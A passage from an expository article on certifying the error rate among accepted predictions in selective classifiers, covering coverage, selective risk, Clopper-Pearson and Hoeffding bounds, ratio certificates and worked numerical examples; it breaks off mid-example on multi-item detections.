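# Selective classification: certifying the error rate among accepted predictions

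## The error rate among accepted predictions is a ratio

A selective classifier either gives a prediction for an input or abstains. The inputs it declines go to a person or to a slower, more expensive model, or are left unanswered. Engineers build such systems where a wrong answer does more harm than a missing one. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a credit-scoring model that leaves doubtful loan applications to a human banker. The checker in *SIFT* (2026) judges the written reasoning of language models and gives a verdict only when its confidence is high enough. People who rely on such a system want to know how often it is wrong when it does answer. Usually their only evidence is a limited set of labelled examples, and it is difficult to draw a conclusion about all future inputs from those.

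### Coverage, joint error rate and selective risk

Most selective classifiers give each prediction a confidence score and answer only when the score is above a threshold. In a neural network, the score is often the largest output of the final softmax layer, which turns raw outputs into positive numbers that sum to one. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) point out in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* that the score only has to rank likelier mistakes lower and need not be a trustworthy probability.

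Let the acceptance indicator $A$ be 1 if the system answers an input and 0 if it abstains. Let the loss $L$ measure how wrong the answer is. In plain classification, $L$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

- Coverage, $E[A]$, is the probability that the system answers an input. (In conformal prediction, a neighbouring field, the same word means how often a set of candidate labels contains the true one. That is a different thing.)
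- The joint error rate, $E[AL]$, is the probability that the system answers an input and gets it wrong.
- Selective risk, $R$, is the expected loss among answered inputs. With 0/1 loss it is the error rate among accepted predictions.

The third is the first divided into the second. The product $AL$ equals $L$ when the system answers and zero when it abstains, so abstentions contribute nothing to its average, and $E[AL] = \Pr(A=1)\cdot E[L \mid A=1]$. Since $\Pr(A=1)$ is just $E[A]$, dividing gives

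$$R = E[L \mid A=1] = \frac{E[AL]}{E[A]}.$$

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define risk this way and note that coverage and risk are both unknown at the outset, because they depend on a distribution of inputs that nobody observes in full. If the system never answers, the ratio is zero over zero. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, leave the ratio undefined in that case and make no claim about it.

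The joint error rate is easily confused with selective risk, and the two can differ greatly. A system that answers a tenth of its inputs and gets a fifth of those wrong has a joint error rate of 2% and a selective risk of 20%. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue that both rates are useful. Selective risk is the relevant rate for a patient whose scan the system has already accepted. The joint rate, which they call generalized risk, is the probability that the system will accept an input and get it wrong, assessed before anyone knows whether the input will be accepted. They prefer it for comparing methods across all thresholds at once.

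### The risk-coverage curve and what people ask of it

Each threshold gives one coverage and one selective risk, and plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. At full coverage, the curve shows the error rate of the ordinary classifier, which accepts every input. At low coverage, it shows the error rate on the inputs ranked as safest. The curve can also be used to evaluate the confidence score. On ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, Geifman and El-Yaniv compared the softmax score with a score based on how much a network's outputs vary when random parts of it are switched off. When each score was set to accept 60% of the images, the error rate among accepted images was 10% with the softmax score and more than 20% with the other.

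A user can pick a point on the curve either by fixing the highest tolerable selective risk and maximising coverage, or by fixing the coverage and minimising the risk. Pugnana and colleagues call these the bounded-improvement and bounded-abstention models. The bounded-abstention model is much easier to set up from data, because its threshold is a percentile of the confidence scores and can be found without labels. The bounded-improvement model needs labels, and it is the one that needs a certificate. It also has to take coverage into account, because a system that rejects everything meets any error target.

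An older formulation assigns a loss to abstention. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, assigned weights in advance to the consequences of each decision a reading machine could make and minimised the expected loss; the alternative criterion was least error at a given rejection rate. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, then worked out the general relation between errors and rejections under the best rule, which is to abstain when the expected loss from answering an input exceeds the loss from abstaining. If an error has a loss of 1 and an abstention 0.1, the system abstains when its chance of error exceeds 10%. Geifman and El-Yaniv preferred an error target because in many applications "meaningful costs are hard to reason", and they give the example of an autopilot handing control back to the driver. Franc, Prusa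 and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, add that the two losses may be in different units. They also prove that, if the true distribution is known, a fixed loss for abstaining, an error target and a coverage target all lead to the same kind of rule, a cut-off on each input's expected loss. Under an error target of 5%, the cut-off is generally above 5%, because easy inputs lower the average and leave room for some harder ones.

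### Selective risk can fall as the threshold loosens

A stricter threshold does not always lower the error rate among accepted predictions. Suppose a system scores four inputs at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and its predictions on them are right, wrong, right and wrong. Lowering the threshold admits them one at a time, giving error rates of 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 therefore increases the error rate from 1/3 to 1/2.

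| Threshold | Answer newly admitted | Coverage | Joint error rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | right | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.75 | wrong | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.65 | right | 75% | 25% | 33% |
| 0.55 | wrong | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Selective risk can rise or fall as the threshold loosens. A looser threshold only adds answers, so the joint error rate and coverage never fall. Selective risk is the ratio of the two, and each new batch of answers pulls it towards that batch's own error rate, which may be higher or lower. *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction* (2024) treats the error rate given an answer as a non-monotone combination of two monotone parts.

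With a perfect ranking, the error rate among accepted predictions would never fall as coverage increased. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) derives this ideal curve. A model with 90% accuracy overall would accept all its correct answers first and make no errors until coverage reached 90%. Beyond that point, its accuracy at coverage $c$ would be $0.9/c$, and its error rate would rise steadily to 10% at full coverage. Real scores rank some wrong answers above correct ones, so the error rate can fall as well as rise as coverage increases.

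Because the error rate can both rise and fall as the threshold drops, a threshold search can't assume that a single boundary separates safe thresholds from unsafe ones. With a target of 40%, the toy system passes at 0.85, fails at 0.75 and passes again at 0.65. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) counts selective classification among the most important cases of non-monotonic loss. It warns that standard conformal risk control, which tunes a threshold to keep average loss under a target, can fail arbitrarily badly when the loss is not monotone.

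### What a confidence bound is

An upper confidence bound is a number, computed from a sample, that lies above the unknown true value except with a small, stated probability. A certificate based on such a bound has two parameters that are easy to confuse. The target error rate $\alpha$ is the highest selective risk the user will tolerate in the system's answers. The failure probability $\delta$ is the allowed chance, over the draw of the calibration sample, that the certificate is false. The calibration sample is the set of labelled examples, kept out of training, on which the developer chooses the threshold and computes the bound. Geifman and El-Yaniv write the requirement as $\Pr\{R > \alpha\} < \delta$, in slightly different notation. If a thousand teams each drew their own sample and issued a certificate with $\delta = 0.05$, we should expect at most about fifty of the certificates to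 be false, and no team could tell from its own data whether its certificate was one of them.

Suppose a fixed classifier makes $k$ errors on $m$ independent labelled examples. The Hoeffding bound uses nothing about the losses except that they lie between 0 and 1. By the inequality in MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality*, applied to the lower tail, the chance that the observed average falls short of the true one by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $\exp(-2m\varepsilon^2)$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the margin to add:

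$$\text{true error rate} \;\le\; \frac{k}{m} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The Clopper-Pearson bound exploits the fact that errors are counts. If the true error rate is $p$, the number of errors follows the binomial distribution, the same one that governs heads in a run of biased coin flips. So one can compute, for any candidate $p$, how likely it is to see $k$ errors or fewer. Start at the observed rate and raise $p$. The observed result becomes less and less likely, and the bound is the value of $p$ at which its probability has dropped to exactly $\delta$:

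$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{m}{j}\, p^{\,j} (1-p)^{m-j} = \delta.$$

Any larger $p$ would make so few errors too surprising to credit. A computer solves this at once, by bisection for instance.

Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) works through a classifier with 38 errors in 100 examples. With a 10% chance of failure split between an upper and a lower bound, the Hoeffding form puts the true error rate between 26% and 50%, and the exact binomial calculation puts it between 30% and 47%. The gap between the two methods widens as errors become rare. With no errors in 100 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the Clopper-Pearson equation reduces to $(1-p)^{100} = 0.05$ and gives an upper bound of 3.0%, while Hoeffding gives 12.2%. Counts of rare events vary little, but the Hoeffding bound depends only on the range of the losses, so it does not tighten when the variance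 is low. The difference will matter a good deal for selective classifiers, which are meant to make errors rare.

Langford also warns against the common shortcut of taking the observed rate plus or minus two standard errors. When no errors are observed, that interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that a hundred examples without an error prove the classifier perfect. The exact bound is valid only if the examples are independent draws from the distribution the system will face and the developer fixed the classifier, including its threshold, before seeing them.

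### Why an observed 3% is not yet a certificate

Suppose a developer has 1,000 calibration inputs. The system accepts 400 of them, and 12 of those answers are wrong. Estimated coverage is 40%, and the estimated joint error rate is 1.2%. Dividing the joint error rate by coverage gives an observed selective risk of 3%. The target is $\alpha = 0.05$ and the failure probability is $\delta = 0.05$.

Three per cent is below five, but the error count and the acceptance count both came from the same finite sample. Another 1,000 inputs from the same source could easily have produced 385 or 415 acceptances, with 9 or 16 errors among them. The observed rate is not a conservative estimate either, because for a fixed threshold it falls below the true rate about as often as above it. Yu and Liu identify the random denominator as the reason selective risk is harder to handle than the ordinary error rate,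 where the number of examples is known in advance.

The observed error rate is noisier when its denominator, the number of accepted predictions, is small. One more error moves the rate by a quarter of a percentage point among 400 accepted answers, but by ten points among ten. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) again uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound this noise. Given $n$ accepted inputs, the observed rate differs from the true one by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2)$. At 95% confidence, that allows a discrepancy of 19 points with 50 accepted inputs and about 2 points with 5,000. Cautious developers choose strict thresholds for safety, but those thresholds leave the fewest accepted inputs for estimating the error rate.

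The way a developer chooses the threshold can also make the observed error rate too low. If a source has a true error rate of 6%, a batch of 50 accepted answers has a 19% chance of containing at most one error, an observed rate of 2% or less. Among ten independent batches, the chance that at least one does so is 88%. A developer who inspects all ten and reports the best will usually report a figure far below the true rate, even without any dishonesty. Real thresholds accept overlapping sets of inputs, so their errors are correlated and the effect is weaker, but it still lowers the reported rate. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes isolated thresholds that appear to satisfy the target only because of random fluctuations in the calibration data. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) labels as naive the rule that takes the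 most permissive threshold whose observed risk meets the target. This rule tends to select such thresholds and can exceed its target on new inputs.

Suppose for now that the developer fixed the threshold before looking at the 1,000 inputs. If the true selective risk were exactly 5%, the 400 accepted answers would contain 20 errors on average. The developer saw 12. Whether that is few enough to certify the 5% target, with at most a 5% chance of being wrong, depends on whether one bounds the error rate among the 400 accepted inputs, the two parts of the ratio separately, or a single quantity that stands in for both.

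## First view: condition on acceptance and count the errors

A second developer wants to certify the same fixed threshold but draws inputs until the system has accepted exactly 400, then checks those 400 answers against the truth. The denominator of the observed error rate is therefore fixed at 400 in advance. Each accepted answer is wrong with probability $R$, independently of the others, so the number of errors is binomial and the Clopper-Pearson bound applies as it would to an ordinary classifier. The first developer drew 1,000 inputs and happened to get 400 acceptances. If both find 12 errors, they have the same evidence about $R$ and should report the same bound.

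The observed error rate is 12 errors in 400 accepted predictions, or 3%, and the developer knows the number of trials, 400, exactly. The worry about a random denominator comes from reading the 3% as 1.2% divided by 40%, two estimates that each have their own error. But the sample size of 1,000 cancels in that ratio, since (12/1,000) / (400/1,000) = 12/400.

The accepted examples are still a valid sample even though filtering by confidence favours easy inputs, because the filter will favour them in the same way after deployment. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for certifying the answers of language and vision-language models, includes a lemma to this effect. If the original examples are independent draws from one distribution, the accepted ones are independent draws from that distribution conditional on acceptance. Selective risk is the error rate on this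 conditional distribution.

### The proof

Let $n$ be the number of calibration inputs, $c$ the coverage, $M$ the number accepted and $K$ the number of errors among them. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) gives a clear version of the proof, which starts by sorting the calibration inputs into three categories. The system rejects an input with probability $1-c$, accepts it and answers correctly with probability $c(1-R)$, and accepts it and answers wrongly with probability $cR$.

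Because the inputs are independent, the three counts follow a multinomial distribution, the extension of the binomial to more than two outcomes. The probability of $m$ acceptances with $k$ errors among them is

$$\frac{n!}{k!\,(m-k)!\,(n-m)!}\,(cR)^k\,\big(c(1-R)\big)^{m-k}\,(1-c)^{n-m}.$$

Collecting the powers of $c$ splits this expression into two factors:

$$\underbrace{\binom{n}{m}c^m(1-c)^{n-m}}_{\Pr(M=m)}\;\times\;\underbrace{\binom{m}{k}R^k(1-R)^{m-k}}_{\Pr(K=k\,\mid\,M=m)}.$$

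The first factor is a binomial distribution for the number accepted, and the second is a binomial distribution for the errors. The coverage appears only in the first factor and the risk only in the second. So given $M = 400$, the errors behave like those of an ordinary classifier on 400 test examples, whatever the coverage.

Now write $U(K,M)$ for the Clopper-Pearson upper bound computed from $K$ errors in $M$ trials with failure probability $\delta$. For each fixed $m$ above zero, the bound falls below the true risk with probability at most $\delta$. The developer didn't choose $M$, so the last step averages over the values it could have taken:

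$$\Pr\{R > U(K,M)\} = \sum_{m=0}^{n} \Pr(M=m)\,\Pr\{R>U(K,m)\mid M=m\} \;\le\; \delta\sum_{m=0}^{n}\Pr(M=m) = \delta.$$

A weighted average of numbers that are all at most 5% is also at most 5%. If the system accepts nothing, the developer sets the bound to 1, which can't be false. The proof doesn't use a confidence bound on $c$.

The guarantee holds within each group of samples that share the same $M$, as well as on average across them, which is slightly more than the argument needs. Statisticians have long had a reason to want this. Ghosh, Reid and Fraser (2010), in their review *Ancillary Statistics*, define a statistic as ancillary if its distribution does not depend on the model's parameters. They trace the practice of conditioning on such statistics to R. A. Fisher, and one of his arguments concerned "relevant subsets" of the possible samples. A developer with 400 accepted answers should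 be compared with other developers who got 400, and the precision available to someone who got 40 is irrelevant. The accepted count is not strictly ancillary, since its distribution depends on coverage. However, its distribution does not depend on $R$, and the set-up does not tie $R$ to $c$. The developer can therefore learn from $M$ how precise the estimate of $R$ will be, but not whether $R$ is high or low.

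The formula uses only $K$ and $M$, so 12 errors in 400 acceptances give the same bound whether the system rejected 600 inputs or 60,000. A developer with a fixed threshold therefore has to label only the accepted inputs. In the running example that means 400 labels instead of 1,000, which matters when each label takes an expert's time.

### The bound for 12 errors in 400

The bound $b$ solves the Clopper-Pearson equation, with the accepted count in place of the sample size:

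$$\sum_{j=0}^{K}\binom{M}{j}\,b^{\,j}(1-b)^{M-j}=\delta .$$

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why this equation has exactly one solution when at least one accepted answer is right. The derivative of the left side with respect to $b$ simplifies to a single negative term, $-M\binom{M-1}{K}b^K(1-b)^{M-1-K}$, so the sum decreases from 1 at $b=0$ to 0 at $b=1$ and equals $\delta$ exactly once. Software usually computes this solution as the $1-\delta$ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters $K+1$ and $M-K$. If every accepted answer is wrong, the bound is 1.

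With $K=12$, $M=400$ and $\delta=0.05$, the solution is $b=0.048$. The developer can certify the 5% target.

The same decision can be made without solving for $b$. Priye and colleagues prove that the bound is at or below $\alpha$ exactly when a binomial variable with $M$ trials and error rate $\alpha$ has probability at most $\delta$ of being $K$ or less. For 400 trials at an error rate of 5%, the probability of 12 or fewer errors is 3.6%, so the certificate is issued. The probability of 13 or fewer is 6.1%, so it would not be issued with one more error.

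The calculation is "exact" in that it uses the binomial distribution without approximation, and its failure rate never exceeds $\delta$. The failure rate can be lower than $\delta$. If the true risk were 5%, a developer with 400 acceptances would issue a false certificate 3.6% of the time, not 5%, because errors come in whole numbers and no cut-off gives exactly 5%.

Hoeffding's inequality on the same 400 accepted answers gives

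$$0.03+\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{800}}=0.03+0.061=0.091,$$

and the certificate fails by a wide margin. In fact the Hoeffding margin alone is 6.1%, so 400 accepted answers could not certify a 5% target even if every one of them were right. It would take 600 without an error. The exact binomial bound needs 59, a minimum that Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, calls the certification floor. For one threshold fixed in advance, the floor is $\ln(1/\delta)/(-\ln(1-\alpha))$, rounded up. Balaji, who studies checkers of language models' written reasoning, also points out that no other non-randomised test of the error count at the same level is more powerful. In that study's experiments, neither a betting bound nor a refinement of Hoeffding's inequality accepted more than Clopper-Pearson for any of 21 pairs of model and confidence score.

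Even with a valid bound, the developer may not get a certificate. With 400 accepted predictions, the classifier passes only if at most 12 are wrong. Its chance of passing is about 58% if the true selective risk is 3%, and about 94% if it is 2%. Priye and colleagues use this calculation to plan sample sizes. For a target error rate of 10%, a true error rate of 5% and $\delta=0.05$, they find that a developer needs 179 accepted examples for an 80% chance of getting a certificate.

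### Selection with Guaranteed Risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv brought this argument to deep learning in 2017. Their method, Selection with Guaranteed Risk, takes a trained classifier, a confidence score, a target error rate, a failure probability and a labelled sample. It sorts the sample by confidence and runs a binary search over the scores. At each step it tries one score as the threshold, counts the accepted examples and the errors among them, and solves the binomial equation. If the bound is below the target, the search moves to a looser threshold. If not, it moves to a stricter one. The search takes $\lceil\log_2 m\rceil$ steps for $m$ examples, and each step gets an equal share of $\delta$. (Whether the proof covers thresholds that the search picks by looking at the labels is a separate question.)

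Their proof for a single step is the one above, using a binomial bound from Gascuel and Caraux (1992) that they call the tightest possible in the setting.

For their first experiment they trained a VGG-16 network, a standard image classifier of the time, to 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes. They used about half of the 10,000 held-out images to choose the threshold and the rest for testing. In all their experiments they set $\delta$ to 0.001, which is very strict. For a 1% target, the chosen threshold accepted 78.6% of the test images, and 0.92% of those answers were wrong. For ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, they used about 25,000 images in each half. Their abstract reports almost 60% coverage for a 2% target on top-5 error, which counts an answer as right if the true class is among the network's five best guesses.

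| Benchmark and network | Target error rate | Test coverage | Test error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 2% | 21.3% | 1.87% |
| ImageNet top-1, ResNet-50 | 2% | 25.9% | 1.64% |
| ImageNet top-5, ResNet-50 | 2% | 59.4% | 1.89% |

The published bounds don't match the equation. At the 1% target on CIFAR-10, the threshold accepted 78.2% of the calibration images, about 3,911, with an error rate of 0.79%, or 31 errors. Geifman and El-Yaniv report a bound of 0.99%, but solving the equation for 31 errors in 3,911 trials at $\delta=0.001$ gives 1.34%, even before dividing $\delta$ among the 13 steps of the search. A classifier with a true selective risk of 1% would make 31 or fewer errors about 11% of the time, far more often than the 0.1% that $\delta$ allows. The ImageNet top-5 result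 shows a smaller gap. About 269 errors in 14,845 acceptances give a bound of 2.2%, where the table has 2.0%. Rounding is too small to account for either gap. The error rate on the reserved test images stayed below the target in every experiment, so the classifiers seem to have met their targets, but at the stated coverages the equation does not support those targets with 99.9% confidence.

The method is still in use. *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) applies it with the same $\delta$ to software that identifies molecules from mass spectra. *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) adopts it for question answering that draws on several documents, after a simpler threshold rule exceeded its target on held-out queries in most random splits.

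*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) returns to CIFAR-10 on a smaller scale. It used a ResNet-18 classifier with 92.9% accuracy, 1,000 calibration images, and a 5% failure probability shared across 315 candidate rules. At a 5% target error rate, a rule based on the entropy of the network's output (a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over the classes) accepted 84.8% of test images, with an observed error rate of 2.05%. Much of the gap between the observed rate and the target comes from giving each rule only 1/315 of the failure probability, which raises the minimum number of error-free acceptances needed to certify the target from 59 to 171. With only 250 calibration images, two of the study's five confidence scores could not certify the target.

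### What the argument assumes and leaves out

The proof relies on independence more than some statements of it suggest. Dong and Shinnou assume only exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration and deployment examples would not change their joint distribution, but their proof then treats the examples as independent. If a hidden common cause makes all the answers right or all of them wrong, the examples are exchangeable but not independent, and 400 of them carry no more information about the overall error rate than one does.

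Milder versions of this are common when a system makes several decisions about the same thing. Balaji had two to four reasoning traces for each mathematics problem but used only one, because traces from the same problem are dependent. The mass-spectra benchmark has 17,556 test spectra from 2,998 molecules, nearly six per molecule. Predictions for spectra of the same molecule probably tend to be right or wrong together, so a binomial calculation that treats the spectra as independent would overstate the evidence. In its simplest form, the argument assumes one decision per independently drawn input.

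The developer must settle both the confidence score and the threshold before seeing the calibration labels. *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval* acknowledges that the guarantee strictly requires separate data for fitting the score. But it fits the score and chooses the threshold on one sample, as it expects practitioners to do, and checks the result on held-out queries.

The binomial equation applies only to 0/1 loss. Suppose a grader instead gives each answer a loss anywhere between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of a summary's claims that are wrong. Conditioning still works, because the losses of the accepted answers are still independent draws with mean $R$. But there are no longer errors to count, so the developer has to use a bound for averages. Hoeffding's bound works, though it is loose, as shown earlier. Two other bounds can be much tighter on the same accepted answers. An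 empirical Bernstein bound narrows when the observed losses vary little, and a betting bound tracks the wealth of a simulated gambler who bets against a proposed average. Geifman and El-Yaniv left other losses for future work. Sometimes the developer can instead restate the task as one with 0/1 loss. Jürgens and colleagues do this for a ranking problem by counting a molecular identification as an error if the true molecule is missing from the top $K$ candidates.

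The certificate covers only the error rate. The 4.8% bound would be the same at 40% coverage and at 0.4%, so a user who also needs a minimum level of coverage needs a separate guarantee for it. Cieślak and Czyżewski (2026), in *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction*, consider an auditor who checks a vendor's claim that some setting of a classifier answers, for example, at least 90% of inputs and errs on at most 10% of those. They use the same pair of binomial distributions as the proof above, with one Clopper-Pearson bound for coverage and another for risk, and divide the failure probability between the two.

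If the developer in the running example gives 2.5% to each bound, the bound on selective risk rises to 5.2%, which is too high to certify a risk below 5%. Giving 3.6% to the risk bound and 1.4% to the coverage bound keeps the certificate. The developer can then claim, with 95% joint confidence, that selective risk is below 5% and coverage is above 36%.

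## Second view: bound errors and acceptances separately, then divide

A developer can also bound selective risk from above by dividing an upper bound on how often the system answers wrongly by a lower bound on how often it answers at all. This method assumes little, so it works for any two averages that can be bounded, even if they aren't counts or come from different samples. It also gives the developer a certified joint error rate and a certified coverage. In the running example, however, the resulting bound is higher than the 4.8% that came from conditioning on acceptance.

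### The certificate and its proof

Write $q=E[AL]$ for the joint error rate and $c=E[A]$ for coverage. Let $q^+$ be an upper confidence bound on $q$ with failure probability $\delta_1$, and $c^-$ a lower confidence bound on $c$ with failure probability $\delta_2$. If both bounds hold and $c^-$ is above zero, then

$$R=\frac{q}{c}\;\le\;\frac{q^+}{c}\;\le\;\frac{q^+}{c^-}.$$

The certificate can be false only if at least one of the bounds fails. By the union bound, this happens with probability at most $\delta_1+\delta_2$, because adding the two failure probabilities can only overcount the samples on which both fail. This holds even if the failures are dependent. If $c^-$ is zero or the quotient exceeds 1, the developer reports 1.

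*Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction* certifies selective risk this way, as one case of a general recipe that bounds each component, takes the worst overall value those bounds allow, and adds up the failure probabilities. The idea is older. In *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, von Luxburg and Franz (2007) observe that people sometimes divided one confidence interval by another as a rule of thumb, usually without justification, and prove in two lines that this is safe.

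In the running example the system accepted 400 of 1,000 inputs and got 12 of them wrong, and the total failure probability is 5%.

| Bounds and failure probabilities | Joint error rate at most | Coverage at least | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Hoeffding bounds, 2.5% each | 5.495% | 35.71% | 15.39% |
| Two Clopper-Pearson bounds, 2.5% each | 2.087% | 36.95% | 5.65% |
| Two Clopper-Pearson bounds, 4.5% for errors and 0.5% for coverage | 1.961% | 36.02% | 5.44% |

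None of these certifies the 5% target. The uneven split does a little better because the error bound is based on only 12 events and gains more from a larger failure probability, but no split gets the quotient below 5.4%. The developer also has to choose the split before seeing the data.

### Opposite directions, and two tempting shortcuts

Selective risk rises with the joint error rate and falls with coverage, so a pessimistic estimate divides an upper bound on the joint error rate by a lower bound on coverage. Using an upper bound on coverage would make the quotient too small.

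Dividing by a lower bound on coverage is guaranteed to give a valid upper bound only when the numerator is non-negative. Yu and Liu work with the accepted loss in excess of the target, $A(L-\alpha)$, whose average can be negative. They say that a valid stand-alone bound on selective risk would divide the upper bound on this average by the lower bound on coverage, then add $\alpha$. But when the upper bound on the average is negative, dividing by a smaller number makes it more negative, and the result can fall below the true risk. The valid divisor is then an upper bound on coverage. Their certificate is unaffected because it checks only whether the upper bound on the average is at or below zero.

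One shortcut is to divide the bound on the joint error rate by the observed coverage. Yu and Liu note that papers on selective conformal risk control use observed coverage when they compare methods. In the running example, the Clopper-Pearson bound with the full 5% failure probability is 1.937%, and dividing by 40% gives 4.84%. This is safe here because it is just above the exact conditional bound of 4.82%, but the conditional argument behind that bound is not always available.

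Suppose the true joint error rate is 2% and the true coverage is 40%, so the true selective risk is 5%. An auditor bounds the joint error rate very closely from a million records, and a colleague estimates coverage from a separate sample of 100 inputs. If the classifier accepts 41 or more of the 100, the error bound divided by the estimated coverage will almost always be below 5%. So the certificate is false about 45% of the time, even though the error bound fails only 5% of the time.

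The other shortcut is to give each bound all of $\delta$. With two Clopper-Pearson bounds at 5% each, the quotient falls to 5.2%, but the proof allows a failure probability of 10%.

### Why low coverage is expensive

Suppose both bounds have the same margin $e$, as two Hoeffding bounds do when they share $\delta$ equally. With observed joint error rate $\hat q$, observed coverage $\hat c$ and observed selective risk $\hat R=\hat q/\hat c$, subtracting the observed ratio from the bound gives

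$$\frac{\hat q+e}{\hat c-e}-\frac{\hat q}{\hat c}=\frac{e(1+\hat R)}{\hat c-e}\;\approx\;\frac{e(1+\hat R)}{\hat c}.$$

The margin $e=\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ depends on the number of inputs, not on how many the system accepted. For 1,000 inputs, it is 4.3 percentage points. Halving the coverage therefore roughly doubles the amount added to the observed risk when $e$ is small compared with the coverage, and more than doubles it when $e$ is larger. With 1,000 inputs, there is no certificate if the observed coverage is below 4.3%.

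If the observed rates stayed as they are, the developer would need about 31,800 inputs for the Hoeffding quotient to certify the 5% target. A Hoeffding bound on the accepted answers alone would need about 3,750 acceptances, or 9,400 inputs. Its margin grows with one over the square root of coverage, so it suffers less when the system answers rarely. The rejected inputs account for the difference. Each contributes exactly zero to the joint error rate, but Hoeffding's inequality allows for as much variation as if the values were spread across the whole range from 0 to 1. (Yu and Liu prove that bounds using only this range can't avoid the factor of one over coverage when they divide by a valid lower bound, as the next section explains.)

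Clopper-Pearson bounds do much better. With $\delta$ split equally between the two bounds, the upper bound on the joint error rate is 1.74 times the observed rate, and dividing by the lower bound on coverage adds another factor of 1.08. Most of the gap between the final bound and the observed rate comes from having seen only 12 errors, and no method can avoid that part of the gap.

Dividing the two bounds also ignores the dependence between errors and acceptances. A sample that happens to have more acceptances tends to have more errors too, and when both rise together the ratio changes little. The union bound still has to allow for a sample with too few errors and too many acceptances. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, describes a similar loss in comparing two classifiers. If the same unknown term, between 0 and 3, appears in both of their risks, it cancels in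 the difference, but bounding each risk separately and then subtracting means allowing for anything from −3 to 3.

The correlation between accepting an input and accepting it wrongly matters more when the error rate is higher. In the running example, the correlation is only 0.13, so using it would help little. If half the accepted answers were wrong, it would be 0.61, and treating the two parts as independent would more than double the estimated variance of the ratio.

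The separate bounds partly make up for these drawbacks because they can hold at every threshold simultaneously. *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction* obtains such bounds from the fact that the joint error rate and coverage can only rise as the threshold loosens. For losses between 0 and 1, this adds 1 to the logarithm in the margin, which raises the bound from 15.4% to 17.2%. For right-or-wrong losses, a sharper inequality removes the extra 1, so the bound stays at 15.4% even though the guarantee covers every threshold.

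### Fieller's interval

Von Luxburg and Franz use a picture to explain the problem of bounding a ratio of averages. With coverage on the horizontal axis and the joint error rate on the vertical axis, selective risk is the slope of the line from the origin to the true point. Two separate confidence intervals form a rectangle around the observed point. Dividing the upper bound on the joint error rate by the lower bound on coverage gives the slope of the line from the origin to the rectangle's top-left corner.

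Fieller's method, from the 1930s, replaces the rectangle with an ellipse whose shape depends on the variances and correlation in the data. The limits are the slopes of the two lines from the origin that just touch the ellipse. Equivalently, one can compute $AL-rA$ for every input at each candidate ratio $r$, and keep $r$ if the average is compatible with zero. The resulting confidence set is exact when the data are normally distributed.

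Fieller's limit treats acceptances and errors as normally distributed, which is a poor approximation when errors are rare. In the running example, the one-sided 95% version of the limit is about 4.4%, below the exact bound of 4.8%. If the true selective risk were 4.4%, a developer would see 12 or fewer errors in 400 acceptances about 10% of the time, twice the allowed failure probability. Fieller's limit is lower because of the approximation, not because it uses the data better.

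Fieller's set can be unbounded because, when the denominator might be zero, the data may not rule out arbitrarily large ratios. Von Luxburg and Franz cite earlier proofs that a method which always returns a finite interval can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence. Selective risk can't exceed 1, so the equivalent here is an upper bound of 1 on the risk when the lower bound on coverage reaches zero. Dividing by the observed coverage doesn't reveal that the true coverage might be zero, provided the system accepted at least one input.

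In simulations with normal and exponential data, von Luxburg and Franz found that intervals from a version of the rectangle method contained the true ratio more than the intended 90% of the time, while Fieller's intervals came close to 90%. They argue for the rectangle method because it requires only a valid interval for each average. An exact method for general distributions requires the distribution of every combination of the two averages, which is rarely known.

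### Several accepted items per input

The binomial argument assumed one decision per independent input, but many systems make several. For each image, the object detector in *Synthesizing Machine Learning Programs with PAC Guarantees via Statistical Sketching* (2021) returns a list of detections, each with a bounding box and a probability. A language model's summary may contain a dozen claims, and a filter may keep only some of them. If $N$ is the number of accepted items in an input and $W$ is the number of those that are wrong, the error rate among accepted items is $E[W]/E[N]$.

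Suppose a detector can return at most 20 boxes per image. On 1,000 labelled images it accepts 8,000 boxes, of which 240 (3%) are wrong. If the developer treats the boxes as 8,000 independent trials, the Clopper-Pearson bound is 3.3%, so the detector appears to meet a 5% target comfortably.

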